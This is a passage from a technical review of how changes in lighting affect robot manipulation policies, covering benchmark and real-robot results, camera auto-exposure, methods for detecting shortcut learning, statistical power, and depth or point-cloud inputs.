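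| Policy | Original success | Success under changed lighting | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.4% | 72.1 |
| Nora | 87.9% | 31.0% | 56.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 29.4% | 49.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 59.1% | 36.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 68.2% | 27.1 |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.6% | 14.6 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 73.0% | 12.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 85.8% | 11.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 87.9% | 9.6 |
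| OpenVLA-OFT trained on all task groups | 97.6% | 91.6% | 6.0 |

Changed lighting reduces success by about 30 points on average, compared with 62 for a new camera viewpoint, 60 for a new starting position of the arm and 23 for new backgrounds. All ten policies lost more from the camera change than from the lighting change.

Such rankings depend heavily on the size of each change, and there is no common unit for comparing changes in lighting with changes in camera position. Fei and colleagues moved the camera to as much as twice its original distance and swung it around the scene by large angles. If they had turned it by one degree and switched off most of the lights, lighting would surely have been the greater problem. So it's not surprising that two simulated benchmarks disagree about how harmful lighting is compared with other changes. The differences between policies within one benchmark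 are very large, and they are more informative because all the policies faced the same lights.

Several newer policies lose very little on LIBERO-Plus when the lighting changes. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) cite another study's result for π0.5, the successor to π0, whose success rate fell by only 0.8 points, from 96.9% to 96.1%. They also trained two versions of OTTER, a much smaller policy that keeps its pretrained vision-language model fixed. These fell from 71.2% to 66.5% and from 77.2% to 70.8%, so a policy doesn't need billions of parameters to keep the loss modest. Their own model fell only from 88.6% to 87.0%, but this result is hard to compare with the others because the simulator told the model where the objects were, so it didn't have to find them in the altered image.

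Under the same lighting changes, *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 98.3% success, and *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports 95.7% for a policy called StarVLA. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 86.8%, and the paper still counts lighting among its difficulties. The ten policies in the table were tested on a preliminary set of tasks. On the final set that Fei and colleagues released, OpenVLA scored 8.1% under changed lighting, π0 85.0% and OpenVLA-OFT 88.7%. Some policies from 2026 are thus no better under changed lighting than a good one from 2025. The best policies score close to the maximum on this part of the benchmark, so they can handle these particular changes in rendered images, but real lighting can affect a camera in ways the benchmark does not include.

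### Recent tests on real robots

In *CLAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the intensity and colour temperature of the light around a two-armed robot that had to put a doll in a box and close the lid. The robot had a camera in its head and one on each wrist. CLAP-RF is the researchers' own policy.

| Policy | Doll in box, original light | Doll in box, changed light | Lid closed, original light | Lid closed, changed light |
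|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 80% | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| UniVLA | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| CLAP-RF | 90% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Averaged over the four policies, success in boxing the doll fell from 80% to 65% under the new light, and success in closing the lid fell from 55% to 42.5%. With a patterned tablecloth or an unfamiliar object instead of new light, the robot closed the lid in 50% of trials on average, so the lighting change lowered this rate the most. These differences are small. If each percentage comes from ten trials, as in the main test of this task, the robot closed the lid five fewer times in 40 attempts under the new light, and the 10-point loss of π0.5 is a single trial. No policy did better under the new light at either stage, so some real loss is likely, but the test can't show whether π0.5 or CLAP-RF handles the change better.

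The effect of coloured light also depends on the task. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) describes real-robot trials under five lighting conditions, with five trials per condition for each task. Success fell particularly in arranging blocks and assembling an equation, because the robot had to pick out specific blocks whose appearance changed a great deal under the coloured lamps. Colour can be relevant to such tasks, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the policy relied on irrelevant image features.

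### A darker room with almost the same image

All of these tests changed the light to change the image, but a camera can undo much of the change before the image reaches the policy. Cowling (2026) shows how much of the change a camera can undo in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*. The experiment used the SO-101, a low-cost six-joint arm, with two ordinary USB cameras, one fixed in front of the scene and one on the wrist. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red balls. Cowling trained four policies on the same 50 demonstrations: ACT and Diffusion Policy, which are two common imitation-learning networks, and the VLAs SmolVLA and π0.5.

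Each policy made one attempt from each of ten fixed ball positions on 5 November 2026, with the room lights on, and repeated the ten attempts the next day, with the lights off and screens over the windows. Average light on the workspace fell from 519 lux, close to the level during the demonstrations, to 45 lux. The robot succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light. No policy's number of successes changed by more than one.

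The change of −2.5 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −23 to +19, so the experiment cannot exclude a moderate loss. Cowling estimates a 2.4% probability that the average loss is at least 20 points and a 19% probability that it is at least 10. The result is weak evidence about any single policy, because the intervals for individual policies extend about 40 points in either direction. If a policy's true success rate had fallen from 70% to 40%, ten attempts at each light level would have had only about a 12% chance of detecting the drop.

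The policies had so little trouble because the recorded video darkened much less than the lighting did. On a scale from 0 to 255, the mean brightness of the front camera's image fell 3%, from 161.3 to 155.9, although the light reaching the camera's position fell by a factor of about 10.7. The wrist camera's image darkened by 19%, from 161.6 to 130.4. Both cameras were on automatic exposure and automatic white balance when Cowling checked them after the low-light trials, so they had most likely compensated for the missing light.

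If the exposure had been locked, the 10.7-fold drop in light would have multiplied pixel values by 10.7^(−1/2.2), or about 0.34, according to the simplified camera formula given earlier. The front camera's mean brightness would then have fallen from 161 to about 55. The policies never received images nearly that dark, so the experiment doesn't show that they would tolerate them.

The low-light images were closer in colour to the demonstrations than the normal-light images were. The front camera's images in normal light were warmer than the training images and 47% more saturated, while those in low light closely matched the training images in both warmth and saturation. In normal light, the wrist camera also picked up a bright reflection on the floor that appeared neither in training nor in low light. These differences went undetected because the light meter read about 500 lux both during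 the demonstrations and in the normal-light tests. If the warmer colours harmed performance, they lowered the success rate in normal light, and the comparison understates any loss caused by low light.

Because of an operator's mistake, Diffusion Policy ran its low-light trials twice, ten minutes apart. It succeeded in seven out of ten both times, but the outcome was the same in both runs for only six of the ten ball positions, about as many as expected if the outcomes were independent. The same network in nearly the same light can succeed from one position and fail from it a few minutes later, which is a reason to distrust differences of one or two successes in this experiment and in others of its size, including the one with the doll.

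The study has other weaknesses, most of which Cowling acknowledges. The two light levels were tested on different days, and the one person who placed the ball and judged the outcome knew the condition. SmolVLA succeeded only twice in normal light, so its successes could fall by two at most. Switching from lamps to screened daylight changed the colour and direction of the light as well as its level. The biggest gap is the lack of a run with locked exposure. The role of the automatic settings is therefore an inference, though the brightness figures make it a convincing one. The study also did not test hard shadows, glare, flicker or light brighter than in training.

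### Why the results differ

The kind of light matters a great deal. The best evidence is the robot with the pear and the nut, because its camera and policy stayed the same while the light changed. It completed about half its trials in dim light and none under the side lamp. This fits the camera arithmetic, since automatic exposure would correct a dim scene, as it apparently did for Cowling, but no single exposure can remove a shadow from half of a table. The trials don't separate the effect of the light from that of the camera, so the policy may have coped with dim light because it tolerates dark images or because the images weren't very dark.

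White balance has a similar limit, since it can correct an even colour cast but not a scene lit only by red. Automatic settings therefore protect a robot best against changes in overall brightness or colour temperature, and least against low sun through a window.

But coloured light and new shadows do not always cause failure. The robot tested by Xie and colleagues faced both and succeeded in 20 of 24 trials. Its policy was trained on several hundred times as many demonstrations, recorded in three locations, with random changes to the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the images. The other policy was trained under one kind of light, without altered colours. This difference in training plausibly explains some of the gap in results, but the experiments also differed in the robot, the network, the task and the strength of the lamps, so comparing them can't show how much.

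Comparisons within individual studies support the same idea. In Factor World, the losses shrank as the number of training environments grew, and each environment had its own lighting. On the preliminary tasks of LIBERO-Plus, the OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all groups of tasks together lost 6.0 points from changed lighting, compared with 11.3 for the standard version. But it lost more from new backgrounds, 14.0 points compared with 4.7, so more varied tasks do not protect a policy against every visual change. With only one policy of each kind, either difference may partly reflect chance in training. Fei and colleagues also trained the all-groups policy further on more than 20,000 simulated demonstrations with varied scenes. On the final set of tasks, this raised its success under changed lighting from 92.7% to 94.9%, a small gain because success was already high.

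Fei and colleagues attribute robustness to changed lighting mostly to the wrist camera. Changed lighting lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success by 11.3 points with the wrist camera and 27.1 points without it, which is good evidence because the two versions are otherwise so similar. The researchers suggest that the close view of the gripper and the object stays fairly stable when the light changes, and they note that some policies could still do many of the tasks when the other camera's image was entirely black. But they overstate the point when they write that policies without a wrist view often lose more than 60 points, since only OpenVLA did. OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera lost 45 points less than OpenVLA, which also has no wrist view. That difference is larger than the effect of the camera, and something else in the design or training of these policies must account for it.

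A wrist camera's image can be less stable than a front camera's. On Cowling's arm, the wrist image darkened by 19% while the front image hardly changed. A wrist camera may help mainly because it shows the last few centimetres of a grasp large and clear, so even a poorer image still contains the details the policy needs. If so, it should help less when the robot has to recognise an object by its colour from across the table.

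Whether a test was simulated does little to explain the remaining disagreement, at least until one knows which lights it used. The total failures under the side lamp and the coloured lamps happened on a real robot, while π0.5 lost less than a point in simulation. Cowling suggests that simulated tests may exaggerate the harm because a renderer changes the image directly, with no exposure control in between. That is reasonable for a change of brightness, but Fei and colleagues varied shadows, highlights and the direction of light, among other things, and a real camera wouldn't have corrected those either.

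### How to test for lighting

Some newer experiments change one property of the light at a time. *RoboLight* (2026) contains 2,800 real-robot recordings in which colour, direction and intensity vary separately. The robot stacks objects under red, green or blue light, hangs up a ring with the lamp in front, behind, left or right, and sorts glittering objects at 140 or 1,400 lux. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) tests an extra bulb that casts shadows separately from a dimmer version of the normal light. *RoHIL* (2026) increases the difference from the training light in steps of 10%, usually with 30 trials per step, on tasks such as plugging in a USB connector. A graded test like this can show how much the light must change before a policy begins to fail, which can't be learned from testing a single new lamp.

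Each lighting property matters only to the extent that it changes the image, so results should include the camera settings. Cowling recommends reporting the exposure mode, gain, white balance and similar settings, which can reset without warning when someone reconnects a camera. Cowling also recommends comparing the brightness and colour of the test images with those of the training recordings. To measure how well the policy itself tolerates a change in light, researchers should lock the exposure at its training value. A test with automatic exposure measures how the camera and policy perform together, which may be more useful to someone who will run the robot that way.

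In either case, the settings should stay the same between recording and testing, even if they are wrong. The flicker filter on Cowling's front camera was set for 60 Hz mains electricity, although the local supply runs at 50 Hz. Correcting it after the demonstrations would have given the policies images unlike those they had learned from.

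## How can a shortcut be detected?

A robot's success rate may drop under a new lamp because the policy learned a false rule about light or because it couldn't cope with an unfamiliar image. Fei and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they moved the target objects in LIBERO-Plus. Success dropped sharply, even for policies that coped well with extra objects on the table, and the researchers concluded that the policies had memorised positions instead of learning to recognise the objects. That may be true, but a new position also requires an unfamiliar arm movement, so a policy that recognised the object could still fail to reach it. Telling the two explanations apart requires recording where the gripper goes. If it closes on empty space where the object used to be, the policy was relying on the old position. If it reaches for the object and misses, the policy probably saw where the object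 was.

### Recombining familiar conditions

The most direct test starts with a relevant factor *u* and an irrelevant factor *v* that varied together in training. It pairs a value of *u* with a value of *v* that never occurred in the same recording, though each occurred in the training data. Most published tests of this kind swap camera viewpoints, but the method works equally well for light.

Suppose the mug stood on the left of the counter in every daylight recording and on the right in every lamplight recording. The policy may have learned to go where the mug is (the position rule) or to go left in daylight and right in lamplight (the light rule).

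| | Mug on the left | Mug on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | Seen in training: both rules send the arm left | New: position rule sends it right, light rule left |
| Lamplight | New: position rule sends it left, light rule right | Seen in training: both rules send the arm right |

The two rules agree in the training conditions and disagree in the new ones. Now imagine that three policies each make 20 attempts in each new combination, with these invented results:

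| Policy | Goes to the mug | Goes to the side that matches the light | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 34 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 31 |

Policies B and C have similarly low success rates, but they fail differently. B carries out the movement that used to go with the light, which is a shortcut. C mostly does nothing recognisable, which neither proves a shortcut nor rules one out, because C may have failed simply because the image was unfamiliar. Even a combination of familiar values can produce an unfamiliar image, for example when the mug's shadow falls where no shadow fell before.

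Both new combinations are necessary, because an arm that goes left whenever it sees an unusual image would appear to follow the light in one and find the mug in the other. It's also worth repeating the two training combinations on the same day to check that the robot still works. The camera's automatic settings can be checked too, to make sure they haven't removed the difference in light.

For tests of this kind, Xing and colleagues report both the success rate and a "degree of shortcut learning", which is a person's judgment of how far the robot tends to perform the task that matches the misleading cue. Both measures are useful because, in their experiments, a policy could stop using the shortcut before it succeeded at the task. A fixed criterion, such as which object the gripper approaches first, would make that judgment less subjective.

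The drawback is that someone has to suspect the right factor in advance. A collection the size of Open X-Embodiment has far too many candidates to test them all, and Xing and colleagues call for tools to find shortcut features automatically.

### Removing an input

A cruder approach is to remove a whole input and check whether the robot still succeeds. Fei and colleagues did this in four ways, and the results differ greatly in what they can prove.

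When every camera image was black, success fell almost to zero, so the policies weren't completing the tasks by replaying a memorised movement without using the images. The test doesn't show which pixels they use, because a policy that relied entirely on the colour of the tablecloth would also fail it.

When only the third-person camera's image was black, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. Success after a camera is removed is stronger evidence than failure, because an unfamiliar black image could itself cause a failure. These policies can evidently do many of the tasks from the wrist camera, but they may still use the third-person camera when it works. The test used normal lighting, so it doesn't confirm Fei and colleagues' belief that the wrist camera protects policies against changed lighting. Changing the light in one camera's image at a time, which is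 easy in a simulator, would test that explanation directly.

They also left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the tasks that require picking out a particular object, and much worse only on the long tasks. Each scene contains several objects, so the policy must have inferred the target from the scene. However, the best guess without an instruction is the task that usually goes with the scene, so a policy could succeed without an instruction and still follow one when given it.

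Replacing the target settles that question because it puts the instruction and the scene in conflict. Success fell nearly to zero. Told to pick up the butter, the robot picked up the alphabet soup, the old target in that scene. In another scene, it was told to fetch the tomato sauce and went for the butter, the old target there. Butter was a familiar target in one scene and a new one in the other, so this is a recombination test with the scene as the misleading cue. Of the four, it provides the best evidence of a shortcut, although that evidence consists of example attempts rather than a count of how often the robot chose the old target.

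The instruction does sometimes affect a policy's behavior. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) changed the target named in the instruction. Some changes had little effect, but replacing "moka pot" with "frypan" cut success from 75% to 30%.

### Gradient maps

Researchers who don't know which feature to suspect often start with a heat map. One kind, the gradient map, shows how much a very small change in each pixel would change the action. To make one, a researcher feeds an image to the policy and picks one number in its output, such as the gripper's sideways speed. A backward pass through the network then gives the derivative of that number with respect to every pixel value. The researcher takes the absolute value of each derivative, combines the three colour channels and draws the result over the image.

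*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) gives the example of the function *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, whose gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂). The gradient map of a linear policy is therefore a picture of its weights. In the version of the earlier gripper-on-a-rail example where the object affects one pixel and the light affects a hundred, all 101 weights equal 1/101. The map is a uniform grey, even though the light supplies 99% of the response in training. A gradient map can reveal that a policy relies on a poster on the wall, but it's poorly suited to detecting a shortcut based on something that affects every pixel.

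Gradients also describe only small changes. Suppose the mug-clearing robot switches from the shelf to the sink once the image becomes yellow enough. Making a morning image slightly yellower, or an evening image slightly less yellow, doesn't change the action. The gradient is therefore zero for both images, even though swapping the light changes the action.

A more basic objection is that some saliency maps may hardly depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, progressively or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. A map that stays the same cannot help find faults in the trained network. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes their second test, which compares maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps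 from one trained on shuffled labels. It lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which both build on the plain gradient, among the methods found to be insensitive to the network's weights and training data.

Later work disputes which methods fail these checks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the checks on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain and guided backpropagation passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that the original tests discarded the sign of each value in the map, which can distort the result for methods where the sign is meaningful. Neither paper disputes that a useful map must depend on the network. But if most methods pass a fair version of the test, passing it is little reason to trust a saliency map of a robot policy.

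In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found that when people use saliency maps to explain game-playing agents, the explanations are often subjective and impossible to refute. They turned claims about Atari agents into predictions about what would happen if the game were changed, then tested those predictions. They concluded that the maps are better for exploring an agent's behavior than for explaining it. The Sonic experiment fits this conclusion, since the scoreboard that the maps highlighted turned out to be only a small part of the problem.

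### Attention maps and other views inside the network

VLAs can also produce attention maps, which need no backward pass. A VLA cuts the image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers. For each part of the action, the network scores how well every patch matches it, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines information from the patches in those proportions. Averaging the weights over the parts of the action gives the attention map.

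A large attention weight means that the network uses a lot of information from a patch, but it does not show what that information is or whether the action would change without it. Earlier layers have also mixed information between patches, so numbers attached to the mug may carry information about the wall. And since the mug itself looks yellow under a yellow lamp, the attention can be entirely on the mug while the policy's action depends on the color of the light.

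Shi and colleagues compared attention with the true positions of the robot and the relevant objects in simulated tasks. The image patch with the most attention lay on the robot or a relevant object in 96% of steps for OpenVLA and 63% for π0.5. Yet OpenVLA failed almost every time under the changed lighting in LIBERO-Plus, which hardly affected π0.5. Well-placed attention therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to lighting, though two policies are too few to establish a general rule.

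Shi and colleagues blocked some connections in π0.5 while it ran to find out which ones matter. When they stopped the action part of the policy from reading the image, success was at most 4% on each of four groups of tasks. When they stopped it from reading the instruction, success stayed above 96% on three of the groups and fell from 93.5% to 39% on the long tasks. This agrees with the blank-instruction test on a different policy, although here the instruction could still influence the action through the image patches, which already contained some information from it.

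Another of their results suggests that such experiments can mislead. On the long tasks, blocking the exchange between image and instruction reduced success to 0%, but also blocking the action part's access to the instruction raised it to 71.5%. It seems likely that the first block put the network into a state it had never been in during training. If the block had only deprived the policy of information it needed, removing still more could hardly have helped. Shi and colleagues also caution against equating failures caused by blocking with failures in unfamiliar surroundings.

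Researchers can also train a small separate model, called a probe, to read a property of the scene from a policy's internal values. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite 2025 work in which Lu and colleagues used probes to read object attributes and spatial relations from OpenVLA, but argue that information can be present in a network without affecting its actions. This matters particularly for lighting, because light changes nearly every pixel. A probe could probably distinguish daylight from lamplight in almost any policy, including one that works perfectly in both.

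### Editing part of the image

Editing the image and recomputing the action avoids some of these problems because it measures how the edit changes the action. *ActGaze* (2026) traces this old idea from image classifiers through game-playing agents to VLAs. Recent work has found that VLAs are sensitive to irrelevant regions of the image.

Zhang and colleagues apply it to π0.5 as follows. They compute the action for the original image and make a blurred copy of the image. They then replace a random selection of patches with their blurred versions, recompute the action, and record the squared difference δ between the two actions. They do this 100 times with different selections. If *q* is the probability that any one patch is blurred and *N* the number of repetitions, the score of patch *i* is

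*S*ᵢ = (sum of δ over all repetitions in which patch *i* was blurred) / (*Nq*).

The score estimates the average change in the action when patch *i* is blurred, regardless of which other patches are blurred. Because other patches are blurred at the same time, even an irrelevant patch gets a positive score. For example, if only one patch matters, blurring it gives δ = 1, and *q* is one half, then that patch scores 1 on average and all the others score 0.5. Only the ranking of the patches is meaningful, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

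They then take the most influential tenth of the image and calculate how much of it lies in irrelevant regions, such as the wall or distracting objects. Across 41 simulated tasks, success rates tended to be lower when the irrelevant share was larger (correlation −0.77). This is promising, but it doesn't show that reliance on the background caused the failures. The correlation pools 18 tasks from training, where average success was 59%, with 23 new ones, where it was 24%. On a new task, a policy may respond to the background because it hasn't learned the task. They also tried five cut-offs and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation.

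The score was compared with attention maps by disturbing irrelevant regions and checking whether larger changes in each map went with larger changes in the action. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for the score and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention, but the score has an advantage because it is itself calculated from changes in the action. It is also slow, taking 5.18 seconds per image compared with 0.079 seconds for a single action, and it requires an outline of every relevant object. A simulator supplies these outlines exactly, but a real robot needs another vision model to estimate them. The method also assumes that there is only one sensible way to proceed. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, a harmless edit may make it switch sides and produce a very large δ.

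The result depends as much on what replaces the hidden region as on which region is hidden. Shi and colleagues covered parts of the image with the surrounding background colour, with black or with a coarse mosaic. The table shows how far π0.5's success rate fell, in percentage points, from an average of 86.6%.

| Hidden region | Background colour | Black | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | 76 | 46 | 29 |
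| Gripper | 53 | 7 | 12 |
| Whole robot | 56 | 14 | 19 |
| Everything except robot and task objects | not applicable | 25 | 8 |

Painting over the gripper in the background colour makes it vanish, while a black patch leaves a clear silhouette. The difference between 53 and 7 points suggests that the policy relies much more on the gripper's position than on its appearance. The last row is harder to interpret because the background seems either moderately important or nearly irrelevant, depending on the fill, and because it includes surfaces such as the table, which can be relevant to the task.

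These methods can miss shortcuts based on lighting. Blurring removes edges and texture but roughly preserves the average colour of an area, so a policy that distinguishes morning from evening by the yellow tint of the picture might act the same after every edit and appear to have no shortcut. Zhang and colleagues argue that the network's patches separate objects from nuisances such as lighting more cleanly than pixels do. But their measure still assigns each location to one region, and lamplight falls on both the mug and the wall. To expose this shortcut, an edit has to change the light over the whole scene while leaving the objects in place, as in the recombination test.

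### How many attempts does a claim need?

Robots succeed or fail partly by chance, so small tests often miss real effects. Cowling calculated that if success fell from 70% to 40%, the probability of detecting the fall would be about 0.12 with ten attempts per condition and 0.72 with 40. Detection here means a p-value below the usual 0.05 in Fisher's exact test, which compares two success rates.

The number needed for an 80% chance follows from a standard approximation. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates and *m* is their average, the number of attempts per condition is

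*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the desired 80% power. For a fall from 70% to 40%, the numerator is (1.379 + 0.565)², or about 3.78, and dividing by 0.09 gives 42. Fisher's test is stricter than this approximation assumes, and the usual correction raises the answer to about 49 attempts per condition, or 98 in all. This fits Cowling's figure of 0.72 for 40 attempts. Smaller drops take far more attempts to detect, and the same calculation for a fall from 80% to 70% gives about 313 per condition.

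A recombination test can need far fewer attempts, because a strong shortcut has a large effect on what the robot does. Suppose the arm goes to the wrong side in 5% of attempts in the training conditions and in 70% when light and position conflict. Recording which way the arm goes in ten attempts per condition would then detect the difference about 80% of the time.

Ruling out a shortcut takes more work than detecting one. If a policy follows the light in only 5% of attempts, 20 attempts have a 36% chance of showing no sign of it. Excluding a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence takes 59 attempts without such an error. Testing several lights raises the risk of a false alarm. Someone who compares five harmless lights with the original, each at the 5% significance threshold, has up to about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm if the comparisons are independent. It helps to decide beforehand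 which light and which wrong movement to test for.

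## Does depth remove the dependence on lighting?

A mug's distance from the camera does not depend on which lamp is on. If a policy received only distances, and the sensor measured them equally well in any light, the policy could not learn to use lamplight to sort mugs, because its input would contain no information about the lamp. In practice, many robots with depth cameras also pass the colour image to the policy, and the depth cameras themselves use light to measure distance.

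### How a camera measures distance

A stereo camera takes two images from slightly different positions and finds how far each point shifts between them. This shift, called the disparity, is larger for nearby points. If the two lenses are a distance *B* apart and have focal length *f*, measured in pixels, then a point with disparity *d* lies at distance

*Z* = *fB* / *d*.

With a focal length of 600 pixels and lenses 6 cm apart, a mug 60 cm away has a disparity of 60 pixels. A matching error of one pixel misplaces the mug by about 1 cm at that distance and by about 4 cm at 1.2 metres. Moving the lenses further apart reduces the error but leaves less of the scene visible in both images. *StereoPolicy* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained robots directly on stereo pairs and got the best results in simulation when the gap between the lenses was about a tenth of the distance to the object.

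Dimmer room light darkens both stereo images alike, so matching usually still works until the images become too noisy. A plain white worktop is harder to match because it has no details. Highlights also cause errors, because a reflection appears at a different place on the surface in each image and matching it gives the wrong distance.

Structured light replaces one of the two cameras with a projector, which casts a known pattern onto the scene. The remaining camera measures how far each part of the pattern has shifted, and the distance follows from the same geometry. A time-of-flight camera sends out light and measures how long it takes to return. For a mug 60 cm away, the round trip takes 4 nanoseconds, and an extra millimetre of distance adds less than 7 picoseconds. Many of these cameras therefore make the light flicker at a known frequency and measure how far the returning flicker lags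 behind.

Structured-light and time-of-flight cameras normally use infrared light. LED lamps emit very little infrared, so switching one on hardly affects the measurement. Sunlight contains a lot of it, which can drown out the pattern a structured-light camera projects or add noise to the delay a time-of-flight camera measures.

### A fourth channel or a point cloud

The simplest way to use depth is to add it to the colour image as a fourth channel, but the policy still receives the colours and can rely on them. In the earlier example of a gripper on a rail, lighting supplied 99% of the policy's response. If the policy also gets a depth reading of the object's position, as strong as its existing position input, gradient descent starting from zero weights converges to a policy in which lighting supplies 100/102 of the response, or 98%. Adding depth makes a better policy possible, but barely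 changes the one that training finds.

The alternative is to convert the depth image into a point cloud. For a pixel in column *u* and row *v* of an image whose centre is at (*c*ₓ, *c*ᵧ), the sideways and vertical positions of the point are

*X* = (*u* − *c*ₓ) × *Z* / *f* and *Y* = (*v* − *c*ᵧ) × *Z* / *f*.

If a mug handle 60 cm away appears 100 pixels to the right of the image centre, it is 10 cm to the right of the camera's axis. If the camera moves back until the handle is 90 cm away, it appears only 67 pixels from the centre, but the calculated offset is still 10 cm. Software then uses the camera's known position to convert the points into the robot's coordinates. *Learning Robotic Manipulation Policies from Point Clouds with Conditional Flow Matching* (Chisari, Heppert et al., 2024) then merges the points from all cameras, thins them to an even density and deletes those outside the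 workspace. Each point can be stored with or without its colour.

*Point Cloud Models Improve Visual Robustness in Robotic Learners* suggests why the format might matter even when both versions contain the same measurements. An ordinary image network combines neighbouring pixels even when they show surfaces a metre apart, such as the rim of a mug and the wall behind it. A point-cloud network receives each point's spatial coordinates and can group points that are close together in space.

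Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Point Cloud Matters*, compared the formats on 19 simulated tasks under normal conditions. With ACT as the policy, average success was 32% for colour images, 34% for four-channel images and 39% for the best point-cloud network. With Diffusion Policy, the task results they list average about 13% for colour images and 23% for four-channel images processed by the same type of network, which is as good as their best point-cloud result. Adding depth as an image lowered success in some other combinations, so its effect depends on the network. These results don't support the paper's broad conclusion that it generally harms performance.

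### Coloured point clouds under new light

*Point Cloud Models Improve Visual Robustness in Robotic Learners* tested whether the format also affects robustness to lighting. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train simulated robots under one fixed light with one fixed camera. Some policies received RGB-D images and others coloured point clouds. They then tested the policies without further training in six lighting conditions: five levels of ambient light, from bright to dark, and a yellow spotlight on the table. They ran 25 attempts per condition and repeated the training three times. The table shows the average reward, the score the robot learned to maximise.

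| Task | Point cloud, original light | Point cloud, changed light | RGB-D, original light | RGB-D, changed light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 325 | 259 | 305 | 126 |
| Lift a cube from clutter | 358 | 349 | 329 | 242 |
| Stack two cubes | 1,721 | 1,465 | 251 | 213 |

When lifting a single cube, the point-cloud policy lost 20% of its reward and the RGB-D policy lost 59%. That gap is much larger than the variation between training runs. In clutter, the point-cloud policy lost 3% and the RGB-D policy lost 26%, but the RGB-D result varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 98) that this gap is less certain. Both policies lost 15% when stacking cubes, although the RGB-D policy had barely learned the task.

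The researchers then trained all the policies on the cluttered task until each succeeded more than 90% of the time. The RGB-D policies did worse than the others under the spotlight and in the darker scenes, but about as well otherwise. Adding more distracting objects produced no clear difference between the formats.

The RGB-D and point-cloud policies differed much more when the viewpoint changed. Tilting or turning the camera by more than about 6 degrees reduced the RGB-D policies' success to zero, while the point-cloud policies kept working as long as the arm stayed clearly in view. On the single-cube task, the point-cloud policy's reward fell from 325 to 280 across all the new viewpoints. That is a loss of about 14% (not the 6% given in the paper's text), compared with 76% for the RGB-D policy.

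Lighting changes the colours in a coloured point cloud just as it changes the colours of pixels, so it is not obvious why the point cloud should help. The network may have relied more on the coordinates. But the researchers also removed distant and irrelevant points, such as the floor, before passing the cloud to the network, and they describe no such step for the RGB-D images. Removing these points took out much of the scene that the light alters, along with any misleading cues in it, so it may explain part of the gain. Testing RGB-D images with the same regions blacked out would separate the two explanations.

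Further training in the changed conditions also suggests that point clouds help more with geometry than with lighting. After a change of viewpoint, the point-cloud policy recovered with about a third as many practice attempts as the RGB-D policy. After a change of lighting, both policies needed about 100 attempts.

### Leaving out colour

A policy that receives no colour at all cannot respond to a yellow tint. Ze, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *3D Diffusion Policy*, built one that turns a small depth image from a single camera into a point cloud, deletes every point outside a box around the workspace and keeps 512 or 1,024 of the rest. A small network condenses these points into 64 numbers, from which a version of Diffusion Policy computes the actions. On six simulated tasks with only ten demonstrations each, they compared it with other inputs:

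| Input | Average success |
|---|---|
| Depth image | 32.0% |
| RGB-D image | 34.7% |
| Colour image | 40.7% |
| Colourless point cloud, not cropped | 45.3% |
| Coloured point cloud, cropped | 72.0% |
| Colourless point cloud, cropped | 78.3% |

Without cropping, the point cloud beat the colour image by less than five percentage points. Most of its advantage therefore came from removing the table and other surroundings, and the comparison doesn't include a colour image cropped to the same region. The choice of network mattered just as much, since success fell to 15.7% when Ze and colleagues replaced their own with PointNet, a common network for point clouds.

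They also trained a real robot to pick up a drill and touch a green cube with it, then tested it once on each of five cubes of other colours. The point-cloud policy succeeded every time. The colour-image policy failed every time, although it had succeeded in seven of ten attempts with the green cube. If colour made no difference, the chance of five failures in a row would be about 0.2%. A third policy, which used plain depth images and so received no colour, also failed all five times. It had succeeded in only one of ten attempts with the green cube, so its failures don't show whether colour matters.

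These experiments changed the colour of the cube but not the light. *RoboManipBaselines* (Murooka, Motoda and colleagues, 2025) changed both, by swapping object colours and projecting random patterns of light onto the scene. Half of the 40 attempts in each setting had these disturbances. The 3D Diffusion Policy, which used no colour, remained robust, while the ordinary Diffusion Policy, which used colour images, did significantly worse. Because the two disturbances occurred together, the test can't show how much of that loss was due to the light. It was also a fairly easy test for the depth sensor, since an ordinary projector emits mostly visible light. Direct sunlight would be harder for an infrared camera.

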